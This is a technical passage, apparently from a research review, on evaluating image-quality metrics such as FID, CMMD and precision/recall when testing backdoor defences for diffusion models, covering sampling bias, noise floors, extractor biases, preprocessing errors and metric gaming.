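| 40,000 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The estimated true FIDs ranged from 0.33 to 1.96, so the plug-in error at 10,000 images was larger than any of them. The error fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$, as the theory predicts, even though the features were not Gaussian.

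RTD was the most accurate method at 50,000 images but useless at 10,000. It used 60% of the images to estimate a rough covariance, and in the smaller sample those 6,000 images were too few to keep the corrections stable for 2,048 features. VALE with a third-order curve was also unreliable at 10,000 images, where its error was 1.01. The researchers recommend RTD for 50,000 images and second-order VALE for 10,000. The calculations took at most two seconds on a data-centre processor, so generating the images takes nearly all the computing time.

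The other feature extractors gave similar results on their own scales. At 50,000 images, second-order VALE reduced the plug-in error for DINOv2 from 6.94 to 1.26, and RTD reduced the error for CLIP from 0.23 to 0.06.

The plug-in errors also varied little between generators. For Inception features, their standard deviation across the seven generators was 0.13 with 10,000 images and 0.03 with 50,000, so most of the bias would cancel when comparing two of these models. Chong and Forsyth's advice never to compare scores at a fixed sample size looks too strict for such models, unless the comparison uses 10,000 images and the true scores differ by only a few tenths, or it uses 50,000 and they differ by only a few hundredths.

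### Testing a defence with a few hundred images

None of these corrections can make a very small test reliable. Chong and Forsyth use subsets of at least 5,000 images, and Chen and colleagues test totals of at least 10,000. Their theory also requires the number of images to be at least some multiple of the number of features.

Subtracting the average from the features of 500 images leaves at most 499 independent differences, so the estimated covariance of the 2,048 features has a rank of at most 499. In at least 1,549 directions the estimated variance is exactly 0, even if the model's images vary there. This raises FID just as a real lack of variety would. If all the features were independent with a standard deviation of 1, each missing direction would add 1 to the score. The increase is smaller for real features, because much of their variance lies in fewer directions.

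If the reference is also a set of 500 images, its covariance has the same limit. The two sets will generally cover different directions, so part of the score comes from variation that one sample happened to include and the other missed. Scaling up the error at 10,000 images by the $1/n$ rule would give a bias of about 72 for 500 images measured against an exactly known reference. The rule is unreliable for samples that small, but the estimate shows why a published FID from 500 images can't be compared with one from 10,000.

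### Measuring the noise floor

A defender can directly measure the effect of sampling by computing the noise floor, which is the FID between two sets of images that the same unchanged model generates from different seeds.

The noise-floor measurement must match the test of the defence, except that both sets of images come from the clean model. If the test compares 5,000 images from the defended model with 5,000 from the clean model on the same prompts, the noise floor needs two sets of 5,000 clean-model images, both generated from those prompts. Using different prompts for the two sets would add variation in subject matter and make the floor too high, so the test could miss real damage.

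Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *HistoFID*, used a similar method for microscope images of breast tissue. They compared two separate halves of one collection, of 25,000 images each, and got an Inception score of 8.5. They used this as a floor and divided other scores by it. Images from a different archive scored 16.3 times the floor.

Dividing by the floor made scores from six feature extractors much easier to compare, while subtracting it hardly helped. However, subtraction is more useful for judging a single defence with one extractor, because the ratio depends heavily on the number of images. In the 100-feature example with samples on both sides, consider a defence that shifts the average features enough to add exactly 1 to the true FID. With 1,000 images per set, the floor is 5.25 and the defended model scores 6.25, a ratio of 1.2. With 10,000 images per set, the floor is 0.53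 and the model scores 1.53, a ratio of 2.9. Subtracting the floor gives 1 in both tests, which matches the damage the defence did.

The number of images can also mislead when many of them are similar. Bhat and colleagues cut about 500,000 microscope images from 2,119 tissue slides, and images from one slide tend to look alike, which may partly explain why their floor was so high. Similarly, a defence test with 1,000 images from only 20 prompts is poor evidence of how the model handles other prompts.

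If the defended model reuses the clean model's seeds, a defence that changes nothing scores exactly 0. But a harmless change to the weights can turn each picture into a different one of equal quality, which raises the score towards the noise floor. If the floor is 6 and the defended model scores 4, every picture may be slightly damaged, or many may be different but just as good. Using new seeds for both sets removes this ambiguity, although it raises the score that an unchanged model would get.

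If the reference is a set of photographs, scoring the clean model with several seeds shows how much its baseline varies.

### When the bias cancels between two models

Suppose the evaluator scores the clean and defended models against the same photographs, using equally many images. The measured increase is

$$\text{true increase} + (\text{bias of defended model} - \text{bias of clean model}).$$

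If the defence hardly changes how much the images vary, the biases in the two scores are nearly equal and cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. This is likely when a defence changes only a few weights and leaves most images almost as they were. The difference can then be accurate even if both scores are far too high.

The biases differ if the defence changes the variety of the images. Suppose a clean model matches the reference exactly in the 100-feature example, and a defence reduces the standard deviation of every feature by 3%. The true FID rises from 0 to 0.09, but the bias falls because there is less variation to estimate:

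| Images | Clean model, expected score | Defended model, expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.25 | 5.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.34 |

At 500 images, the defence appears on average to have improved the model. A defence that made images more varied would instead have a larger bias, which would exaggerate the damage or hide an improvement. Repeating the test with more seeds doesn't remove the bias, because it is the same in every run.

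The evaluator can check whether the two models' scores have different biases by computing both scores at several sample sizes, such as 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 images. If the gap between the scores stays the same, apart from random variation, the biases are probably similar. If the gap grows or shrinks steadily with $1/n$, the biases differ, and the evaluator should extrapolate both scores before comparing them.

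### Repeating the test and setting a margin

Even when the bias cancels, random variation remains. An evaluator can estimate it by repeating the test with new image seeds and reporting the average increase in FID and its spread. If the defence retrains the model, the evaluator should repeat the training as well, because another training run might produce a better or worse model, and new image seeds don't capture that variation.

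A defender who wants to claim that quality is intact should also decide beforehand how large an increase in FID would be acceptable, because otherwise almost any result can be called a small change. Suppose the limit is 1.0, and five runs give increases of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.5, and a one-sided 95% confidence bound puts the true average increase below about 0.65, so the defence passes.

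Now suppose the average is still 0.5 but the standard deviation across runs rises to 0.8. The upper bound is then about 1.26, so the defence fails. An ordinary significance test would find no difference between the clean and defended models, and a paper might report this as evidence that the defence preserves quality, even though the runs vary too much to rule out an unacceptable loss.

The limit should reflect damage that matters to users. One way to choose it is to damage clean images by known amounts and measure how much the FID rises. The engineers whose model draws cats for dog prompts would replace the dog pictures, which make up 3% of the set, with pictures of cats. If the FID rises by less than it varies between seeds, they need a different test for that error.

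## Experiments on the feature extractor and image processing

Generating more images makes an FID estimate more precise, but it cannot recover information that the feature extractor discards. If a defence changes images without changing their Inception-v3 features, the score stays the same, however many images are used. Conversely, changes that nobody would notice, such as a different method of shrinking the images, can move the score by several points.

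### What Inception-v3 learned to ignore

Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet only to pick the right category for each image, so its features may leave out anything that doesn't help with that choice. The 1,000 categories include several kinds of cat but no "person" or "face".

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, point out that FID's 2,048 features are one linear step away from the category scores, so they correspond almost directly to categories. Each feature is an average over an 8 by 8 grid of positions in the image, so it records how strongly a pattern appears but largely discards its location. ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, so a defence that kept fur realistic but put the legs in the wrong place might raise FID less than a viewer would expect.

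To find out which parts of a picture affect FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues took 50,000 real images and 49,999 generated ones, added one more generated image, and calculated how strongly FID depended on the features at each position in that image, which gave a heatmap. For StyleGAN2 portraits, the most influential regions were usually outside the face, on the object matching Inception-v3's top predicted category, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. The average heatmap over 50,000 portraits showed the same pattern. In pictures of cats, the most influential regions were mostly on the cat, though background objects such as washbasins also affected FID.

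As a check, they added noise to either the more or the less influential half of the pixels, and noise in the more influential half raised FID more. FID is therefore less sensitive to faces than to some of the objects around them, which matters for a backdoor such as Rickrolling, whose target is a singer. A defence might remove him by making the model worse at faces in general, and FID would be relatively insensitive to that damage.

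### Lowering FID without better pictures

If FID depends mainly on categories, matching categories alone should lower it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how often each category was the top prediction across 50,000 real images, then selected generated images to match those counts. FID fell by 8% to 11% across five image collections. The same distance calculated from CLIP features fell by only 0.3% to 2.1%.

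They then drew 50,000 images from 250,000 generated portraits, using probabilities adjusted to minimise FID itself. The generator stayed the same throughout. The table gives the Fréchet distance for four feature extractors, including ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and SwAV, a network trained without category labels.

| Extractor | Random selection | Selected for low FID | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
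| Inception-v3 | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% |
| ResNet-50 | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37% |
| SwAV | 1.42 | 1.24 | −13% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4% |

The selected portraits looked no better, even though FID fell by two thirds, which would normally count as a breakthrough. The images most likely to be selected had visible flaws about as often as those least likely to be. Kernel Inception Distance (KID) uses the same features as FID, so it also fell, by 87.5%.

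A second comparison suggests that the small change for CLIP was not simply due to CLIP features responding weakly to everything. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared a StyleGAN2 model with Projected FastGAN, a GAN whose training relies on a network that had already learned ImageNet categories. The two models had similar FIDs, but Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces. The CLIP-based distance reflected this difference and was about 40% lower for StyleGAN2. Projected FastGAN had apparently picked up ImageNet statistics during training, without anyone trying to manipulate the score.

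Most defences make a smaller change than this, since they adjust one existing model. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues think FID is generally reliable for such changes and that problems arise when two models differ greatly in architecture or training. That is reassuring for a defence that edits a few weights, but their evidence is informal, drawn from conversations with people who had together trained more than 10,000 models, and none of it concerns backdoors.

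### Replacements for Inception-v3

Between 2022 and 2024, three research groups tested other extractors and recommended replacing Inception-v3. In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) wanted a test in which the true quality of each model was known, so they created 100,000 small pictures with Image-GPT, a model that also gives the exact probability of each picture. They trained other models on these pictures and measured how far each was from the true distribution using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

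FID and the KL divergence ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70. Ignoring ties, they put about 85% of pairs of models in the same order. For FID-infinity, which extrapolates to an unlimited number of images, the correlation was 0.81, or about 90% of pairs. FID followed the broad trend but fluctuated too much to separate models of similar quality, and a clean model and a defended one are usually similar in quality.

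Betzalel and colleagues also compared Inception-v3 with CLIP. They fitted a Gaussian to each model's features of 20,000 photographs of wild animals, then looked for the least probable of 10,000 generated images. Many of the images found with CLIP features had obvious defects, while most of those found with Inception features looked normal. They recommended CLIP features because of this result and because random one-dimensional projections of those features were closer to Gaussian. This is modest evidence for replacing Inception-v3 with CLIP, since it is based on a small number of pictures and the shape of the feature distribution. The ranking test covered only scores based on Inception-v3.

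Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger experiment comparing extractors with human judgement in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images for each of 41 combinations of model and training dataset. More than 1,000 paid participants judged whether single images were real or generated, giving 207,000 answers. The study rated a model as more realistic when participants made more errors.

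Images from diffusion models fooled people most often on three of the four datasets, and about as often as images from GANs on the fourth, which consisted of portraits. Yet GANs often had the better FID. Except on CIFAR-10, the simplest dataset, no common metric based on Inception-v3 correlated strongly with people's answers. Stein and colleagues found that differences in variety did not explain this mismatch, but replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2 largely removed it.

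Heatmaps suggest why. With DINOv2, the distance depended on an image's overall structure as well as its main objects, whereas with CLIP it depended mostly on the main objects, perhaps because captions rarely describe texture or fine detail. The version of CLIP also mattered. The large ViT-L/14 matched human judgements far better than Inception-v3 did, but the small ViT-B/32 matched them poorly. Betzalel and colleagues based their recommendation on ViT-B/32, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used it for their checks. A paper that reports "CLIP features" should therefore name the exact model.

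Stein and colleagues found that the Fréchet distance computed with DINOv2 features gives more weight to realism than to variety. A model with little variety within each category still scored very well. The distance also can't detect when a model copies its training images. None of the 41 models generated images from text prompts, so the study provides no direct evidence about Stable Diffusion's outputs.

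Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, did test text-to-image models. They replaced both parts of FID, using the large version of CLIP for the features and a kernel distance, like KID's, in place of the Fréchet formula. They call the result CMMD, for CLIP maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\mathrm{CMMD} = 1000\left(\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)\right), \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

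Here $x$ and $x'$ are the features of two random reference images, $y$ and $y'$ are the features of two random generated images, and $\sigma$ is 10. The kernel $k$ measures similarity. It equals 1 for identical features and approaches 0 as they move apart.

Unlike FID, the true kernel distance is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical. Jayasumana and colleagues demonstrated this by splitting a Gaussian cloud of points into four clusters and moving them apart while holding the overall mean and covariance constant. The Fréchet formula gave 0 at every step, but the kernel distance rose to 244.9. They also found that CMMD is stable with far fewer images than FID needs.

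Their main test used Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture in several rounds. They stopped one version early so that its pictures would be worse, then asked people to compare the two versions on 1,633 prompts. Three raters judged each pair:

| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

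FID and KID were both better for the version that people liked less, while CMMD was better for the one they preferred. Extrapolating FID to unlimited images did not correct its ranking, since FID-infinity was still worse for the preferred full version (20.16, against 17.19 for the other). The comparison is limited because it covers only one pair of versions, and because the raters judged images for one set of prompts while the scores came from another, the COCO captions.

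A second experiment tests damage closer to what a defence might cause. Jayasumana and colleagues encoded Muse's pictures as compressed latent codes, replaced 20% of the codes at random and decoded the result. The pictures were visibly worse, but their FID against COCO improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. Stable Diffusion's pictures showed the same pattern. Heusel and colleagues had shown that FID rises with blur and with noise added directly to the pixels, but a retrained diffusion model makes its errors in the latent, before decoding, so those tests are weak evidence that FID would detect them.

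CMMD inherits CLIP's emphasis on main objects and can miss specialised content. *M3-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate generated X-rays and other medical scans, notes that CLIP learned from everyday images, so its features lack the information needed to judge anatomy or disease. Like FID and KID, CMMD does not account for which prompt produced which image.

### Resizing, compression and software versions

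Software has to resize an image before any extractor processes it, and may already have compressed it. Shrinking an image properly means averaging neighbouring pixels, over a wider area the more the image shrinks. The standard FID programs for the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow used an area of fixed width, which skips some pixels and turns fine detail such as hair into jagged patterns, an error called aliasing.

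Parmar and colleagues measured the effect by shrinking portraits from 1,024 pixels across to the 299 that Inception-v3 requires. Their standard was the bicubic method of PIL, an image-processing library that adjusts the averaging width. In the table, the first column of scores compares photographs with the same photographs resized differently. The second and third columns compare photographs with StyleGAN2 images. For the second, they resized only the generated images by the named method, and for the third, they resized both sets by it.

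| Resizing method | Same photographs | Generated images only | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| No averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Resizing alone can put two sets of the same photographs more than 4 FID points apart, which is more than the 2.98 between StyleGAN2's images and real photographs. Using the same resizing method for both sets removes most of the problem, but methods that cause aliasing still hide some real differences and give slightly lower scores. Parmar and colleagues also found that the choice of method can change which of several models has the best FID. The effect is probably smaller for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because its images are normally 512 pixels across and need less shrinking.

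An evaluator can easily mismatch the resizing by accident, for example by downloading precomputed statistics for the COCO photographs and resizing the generated images with a different program. If the clean model's score comes from an earlier paper and the defended model's score is newly calculated, differences in software may explain some or all of the gap between them.

File formats cause similar errors. JPEG compression discards detail that people rarely notice. Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel-wide portraits as JPEG files at quality 75, PIL's default, and measured an FID of about 21 against the uncompressed versions, although the two sets looked the same. The effect was weaker for larger images.

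Compression can also improve the score. A StyleGAN2 model trained on JPEG photographs of churches did not fully reproduce their compression artifacts, and saving its output as JPEG at quality 87 lowered its FID from 4.00 to 3.48. If the reference photographs are JPEG files, a defended model could therefore score better than the clean one just because its images were saved in a different format.

"Inception-v3" can refer to different networks, because PyTorch and TensorFlow distribute versions with different weights. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured an FID of 5.30 for a StyleGAN2 generator with the TensorFlow weights and 3.69 for the same generator with the PyTorch weights. The standard deviation between repetitions was only about 0.05, so averaging over more seeds would not have revealed the discrepancy.

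Parmar and colleagues released Clean-FID, a program that standardises the resizing method and supplies matching reference statistics. This makes scores comparable, but the features still come from Inception-v3. Jayasumana and colleagues used the recommended kind of resizing, and FID still gave a better score to the worse version of Muse.

### Training a model to lower its FID

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues lowered FID only by selecting images. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained generators directly on FID in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*. This had been impractical because a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, while one training step handles about a thousand. They solved this by keeping running averages of the feature statistics over many steps and using only the newest images to update the model.

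Training one ImageNet generator on Inception features in this way reduced its FID from 3.31 to 0.81. This is better than the FID of 1.68 between ImageNet's 50,000 real validation photographs and its training photographs. In a preference study, however, people chose real photographs more often than images from the strongest generator tested, which Yang and colleagues had trained on three extractors at once.

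To measure the remaining gap, Yang and colleagues calculate a ratio for each extractor $e$:

$$r_e = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_e(\text{generated images}, \text{training photographs})}{\mathrm{FD}_e(\text{validation photographs}, \text{training photographs})}.$$

FD is the Fréchet distance, calculated with the same formula as FID but with the features of extractor $e$. Real validation photographs score exactly 1. The average of $r_e$ over six extractors is a score called FDr⁶. Besides Inception-v3, DINOv2 and CLIP, the six include ConvNeXt-v2, a newer convolutional network; MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images; and SigLIP 2, which matches images with text much as CLIP does. The table compares the original generator with two trained versions:

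| Extractor | Original | Trained on Inception | Trained on Inception, SigLIP and MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt | 1.93 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| DINOv2 | 10.13 | 7.52 | 4.65 |
| MAE | 13.81 | 8.51 | 2.36 |
| SigLIP | 31.03 | 26.02 | 6.94 |
| CLIP | 23.30 | 21.07 | 9.81 |
| Average (FDr⁶) | 13.70 | 10.81 | 4.20 |

Training on Inception features cut the Inception ratio by three quarters but the CLIP ratio by only a tenth. The average fell from 13.70 to 10.81, so the images had improved somewhat, though far less than their FID had. In another generator, JiT-B, training on Inception features lowered FID from 3.71 to 0.76 while FDr⁶ rose from 15.65 to 22.48. Part of that rise may have occurred because the training also converted JiT-B from many-step to one-step generation.

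FDr⁶ depends on which six extractors go into the average, and it still compares only means and covariances. The extractors with the largest ratios also contribute most to the average. SigLIP and CLIP account for about two thirds of the original generator's 13.70. A defence could double the Inception ratio from 1.98 and raise the average by only 0.33, so the six separate ratios are more useful than the average alone.

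FID can fall even when images are visibly damaged. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) left the generator unchanged and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower FID when added to every image. The pattern they found was plainly visible, yet it reduced FID from 3.31 to 2.56. A defence that added this noise to its images would pass any test that only limits how much FID may rise.

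Noise can lower the FID because the generated images started at some distance from the photographs. If the noise shifts the average features of the generated images towards those of the photographs, the mean term shrinks, however bad the pictures look. A similar shift would raise the score if the reference set consisted of the clean model's own images and the defended model matched them closely, because there would be almost no gap for the noise to close.

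Gao and colleagues use the general term Fréchet hacking for cases where the distance used in training keeps improving while image quality, or the distance under other extractors, stalls or gets worse. During one stretch of training on Inception features, the Inception ratio fell by 29.4% while the CLIP ratio rose by 8.5%.

Training on more extractors reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. After Yang and colleagues' method trained JiT-B on Inception-v3, SigLIP and MAE, the average over all six extractors was 5.53. The average over the three left out of training was 8.45, which implies about 2.6 for the three used in training. Gao and colleagues' own method adds an extractor trained to find the remaining differences between real and generated images. It lowered the average for the three left-out extractors to 6.03, still six times the value for real photographs.

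### How to report the score for a defence

An evaluator should process the reference, clean and defended images with the same image size, file format, resizing program and extractor weights, and name all of these in the paper. Saving the generated images as lossless PNG files avoids compression errors. Rerunning the clean model's images through this pipeline avoids borrowing a baseline from another paper. As a quick check, an evaluator can put one set of images through both the route used for the clean model and the route used for the defended one. The FID between the two resulting sets should be 0.

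The evaluator should also report the distance for at least one extractor that is not an ImageNet classifier. DINOv2 has the best evidence of agreeing with human judgements of realism, and CMMD has some evidence from text-to-image models. Neither needs new images, so this adds little extra work. If FID barely changes but the DINOv2 distance rises well above its noise floor, the defence has changed something that Inception features largely miss, and people need to look at the images to decide whether it matters.

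Raw Fréchet distances from different extractors are not comparable because each extractor has its own scale. Multiplying every feature by 10 multiplies the distance by 100, even though the images are the same. When Bhat and colleagues compared two halves of one collection of microscope images, the distance ranged from 5.9 to 175.2 across six extractors. An increase of 1 in FID may therefore be more serious than an increase of 20 in the DINOv2 distance.

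Dividing scores by each extractor's noise floor reduces the differences in scale, but the extractors can still disagree. Bhat and colleagues did this before comparing two generators of tissue images. With CONCH, an extractor trained on microscope images and captions, the generators scored 1.42 and 2.52, but with Inception-v3 their scores were close. An evaluator should therefore choose the extractors before seeing the results, because choosing afterwards makes it easy to report the one that shows the least damage.

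A defence can exploit FID directly only if it uses Inception features or FID itself, for example in training or to choose which images to return. For such a defence, a low FID mostly shows that the optimisation worked, so evidence of image quality has to come from extractors the defence did not use. The same applies to a defence that trains on CLIP features and reports CMMD.

A defence that retrains the denoising network only to predict noise, or that rewrites prompts with a language model, does not compute Inception features, so it cannot optimise for a low FID in this way. Its FID can still be unintentionally misleading. For instance, PEPPER adds harmless details to prompts, and extra background objects can change the mix of ImageNet categories, which can raise or lower FID without any change in quality.

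Developers can also optimise for FID without using it in training, for example by trying 50 settings of a defence and publishing the one with the lowest FID. They can reduce this problem by choosing the setting with one extractor and reporting the final result with another, on new images.

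## Experiments on whether a lower FID means better images

In several experiments, FID fell as the images got worse. A defence could therefore reduce image quality without raising FID, even in a study that avoids all the errors described so far. Suppose such a study compares 30,000 images with COCO photographs, processes every set in the same way, and reports an FID of 14.1 before the defence and 14.0 after it. Researchers would normally conclude that the defence preserved image quality, but this assumes that worse images would have raised the score.

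### Precision and recall

Generated images can differ from a reference set because individual pictures look wrong, or because the pictures all look fine but cover too little of the set's variety. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, proposed measuring these two problems separately because a single score such as FID does not distinguish them. Here, precision measures realism and recall measures variety. Neither term refers to how well a detector catches triggers.

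In *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) defined precision and recall as they are used in the experiments below. In feature space, they draw a sphere around each reference image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour in the reference set. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these spheres. Recall is the share of reference images that fall inside at least one sphere drawn the same way around the generated images.

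A model that generated only well-lit, front-facing portraits could have a precision near 1 and a recall near 0. Developers can push a GAN in this direction by truncation, which means sampling its random inputs from a narrower range. The images become more reliable but less varied, so precision rises and recall falls.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared four setups of StyleGAN, which generates portraits. One setup produced good faces with limited variety. Another had almost the same FID and much more variety, but nearly all its faces were visibly broken. The setup with the best FID also produced some distorted faces. In these tests FID depended more on variety than on the quality of individual images, so a defence that damaged faces while making poses and backgrounds more varied might leave FID about the same.

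Recent generators show similar mismatches. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) compares StyleGAN-XL with the diffusion model DiT-XL/2. Their FIDs are close, at 2.09 and 1.92, but StyleGAN-XL scores worse on separate distances for fidelity (76.2 against 58.0) and coverage (62.6 against 53.9), where lower is better. These two models differ far more than a clean model and its defended version usually do.

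Precision and recall have weaknesses too. One unusual reference image can have a very large sphere, and poor images that fall inside it count as realistic. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes two variants, density and coverage, which are less sensitive to such outliers.

### Stronger guidance and more steps

In a diffusion model, the usual way to trade variety for fidelity is classifier-free guidance, the amplification of the prompt's effect that Stable Diffusion applies at each denoising step. If $\epsilon_c$ is the noise predicted with the prompt and $\epsilon_\varnothing$ the noise predicted without it, the sampler uses

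$$\epsilon_\varnothing + \omega(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing),$$

where $\omega$ is the guidance scale. A scale of 1 uses the prompted prediction as it is, and larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. A common setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is 7.5.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced the method and tested it on ImageNet. One model had its lowest FID, 2.43, at a guidance scale of 1.3, and its FID rose to 21.5 at a scale of 5. Stronger guidance made the pictures match their category better, but they varied less and their colours were oversaturated. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) reports the same loss of variety in Stable Diffusion 1.4, where recall fell as guidance increased.

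*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) varied the guidance scale in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30,000 COCO captions. It scored the images with FID, CMMD, the CLIP score and ImageReward, a model trained on human feedback to predict how much people will like an image made for a given prompt. Higher is better for the CLIP score and ImageReward.

| Guidance scale | FID | CMMD | CLIP score | ImageReward |
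|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 8.44 | 0.567 | 25.15 | −0.29 |
| 3.5 | 9.14 | 0.542 | 25.69 | −0.09 |
| 5.5 | 12.03 | 0.562 | 26.11 | 0.07 |
| 7.5 | 14.13 | 0.589 | 26.30 | 0.15 |
| 8.5 | 14.90 | 0.603 | 26.37 | 0.17 |

FID was best at the lowest scale, where sample pictures had degraded details or did not fully match their prompts. CMMD had the same problem above a scale of 3.5.

With even weaker guidance, FID and the other scores improve together as guidance increases. *Analysis of Classifier-Free Guidance Weight Schedulers* (2024) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with guidance that grew during denoising. As the overall strength increased, FID fell from 28.2 to 11.8 and then rose to 15.9, while the CLIP score improved throughout.

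ImageReward scores both how good a picture looks and how well it fits the prompt. FID does not use the prompt, which explains part of the conflict between the two metrics. Some of the rise in FID may also come from real faults caused by strong guidance, such as oversaturated colours.

Changing the number of denoising steps is a cleaner test, because extra steps mainly reduce numerical error in each image. In *Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, increasing the steps from 20 to 50 raised ImageReward from 0.10 to 0.15 but worsened FID from 13.4 to 14.1. The CLIP score fell slightly, from 26.37 to 26.30, so the evidence that the images improved comes from ImageReward.

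Lee and Kim use the term "sign reversal" for cases where a change that improves individual images raises FID. They object to the common practice of accepting a new sampling method or a faster version of a model as long as FID doesn't rise. If worse images can lower FID, an unchanged or lower score is no evidence that image quality was preserved.

In *Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, a method called Selective Guidance improved FID but made the images worse. It leaves guidance out of some steps to save computation, which cut the number of network evaluations from 100 to 70. FID improved from 14.1 to 12.9 and CMMD from 0.589 to 0.561, but ImageReward fell from 0.15 to −0.07, and the images had less detail and matched their prompts less well. Accepting a backdoor defence because FID did not rise could miss the same kind of damage.

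### Which differences raise the score

To find out why FID rises with more steps, Lee and Kim used their split of the score into directions in feature space. It relies on the map from the reference cloud to the generated one, $T(x) = m_2 + A(x - m_1)$. For Gaussian features, FID is the average squared length of the move from $x$ to $T(x)$. The contribution of a direction $w$ is the average squared length of the move along $w$ alone:

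$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^\top(x - T(x))\right)^2\right] = \left(w^\top(m_1 - m_2)\right)^2 + w^\top(I-A)S_1(I-A)w.$$

The first part comes from the difference in means and the second from the difference in covariances. By Pythagoras's theorem, the contributions of any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to FID.

In the earlier two-feature example with a correlation of 0.8, each feature contributes 0.21 to the FID of 0.42, even though its own mean and spread are correct. If the FID is instead split along the directions given by the sum and the difference of the features, the contributions are 0.12 and 0.31. Lee and Kim choose the directions that put as much of the FID as possible into the first few.

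A direction is a list of 2,048 weights, so they used CLIP to interpret it. They wrote two opposing descriptions for each of 24 concepts, such as a single clean subject and a cluttered scene. For each concept, they found the 10% of COCO photographs closest to each description and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features. They then approximated each main direction as a combination of a few concepts. The direction with the largest contribution was mostly "composition simplicity".

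Lee and Kim then generated images with 15 to 50 steps, in increments of five, keeping the directions fixed. The top direction accounted for 66% of the rise in FID. With more steps, the average generated image moved further towards simple, single-subject pictures and away from COCO's busier scenes. Several hundred other directions also contributed more to FID. In the remaining directions, extra steps reduced the variance of the generated images by about 1.5%, which lowered FID, but not enough to cancel the rise.

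The label for the top direction is approximate because that direction is almost identical to the difference between the two sets' average features, which can mix several concepts. When Lee and Kim measured the composition concept by itself, it accounted for 39% of the rise, still a large share for one concept. With DINOv2 features, the top direction at 50 steps was again mainly composition, although the fit was weaker.

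An evaluator could apply the same decomposition to a defence. The engineers whose model draws cats for dog prompts could measure the shift along the direction from the average dog picture to the average cat picture, if they already suspected that confusion. This avoids adding up sampling error from 2,048 directions, so a small shift would be easier to see.

### How the reference photographs change the result

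Adding generation steps can raise or lower FID, depending on the reference photographs. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 for six reference sets, using the same eight step counts for each. ImageReward generally rose with more steps, but FID rose for some sets and fell for others.

They described each set by two properties of its features. Density is the average of $-\log d$, where $d$ is an image's distance to its 80th-nearest neighbour, so a higher value means that the images are closer together. Effective rank measures how many directions the features spread over:

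$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the centred feature matrix divided by the sum of them all. If the features varied equally in $r$ directions and not at all in the others, the effective rank would be $r$. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation in FID across the eight step counts precision or recall could explain on its own.

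| Reference set | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | −2.36 | 1,220 | Falls | 95% | 0% |
| FFHQ (faces) | −2.48 | 1,243 | Falls | 99% | 67% |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | −2.74 | 1,341 | Nearly flat | 73% | 3% |
| COCO | −2.67 | 1,337 | Rises | 68% | 83% |
| ImageNet | −2.68 | 1,431 | Rises | 69% | 95% |
| Flickr30K | −2.80 | 1,341 | Rises | 31% | 85% |

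FID followed precision more closely on the face sets, but recall more closely on COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K. On those three, a loss of variety could therefore raise FID even if individual images improved.

Lee and Pak fitted a line to FID against the number of steps for each set, and the slopes differed significantly between sets (p < 0.001). Density accounted for 71% of the variation in slopes and effective rank for 66%. With ImageReward instead of the number of steps, the figures were 55% and 53%.

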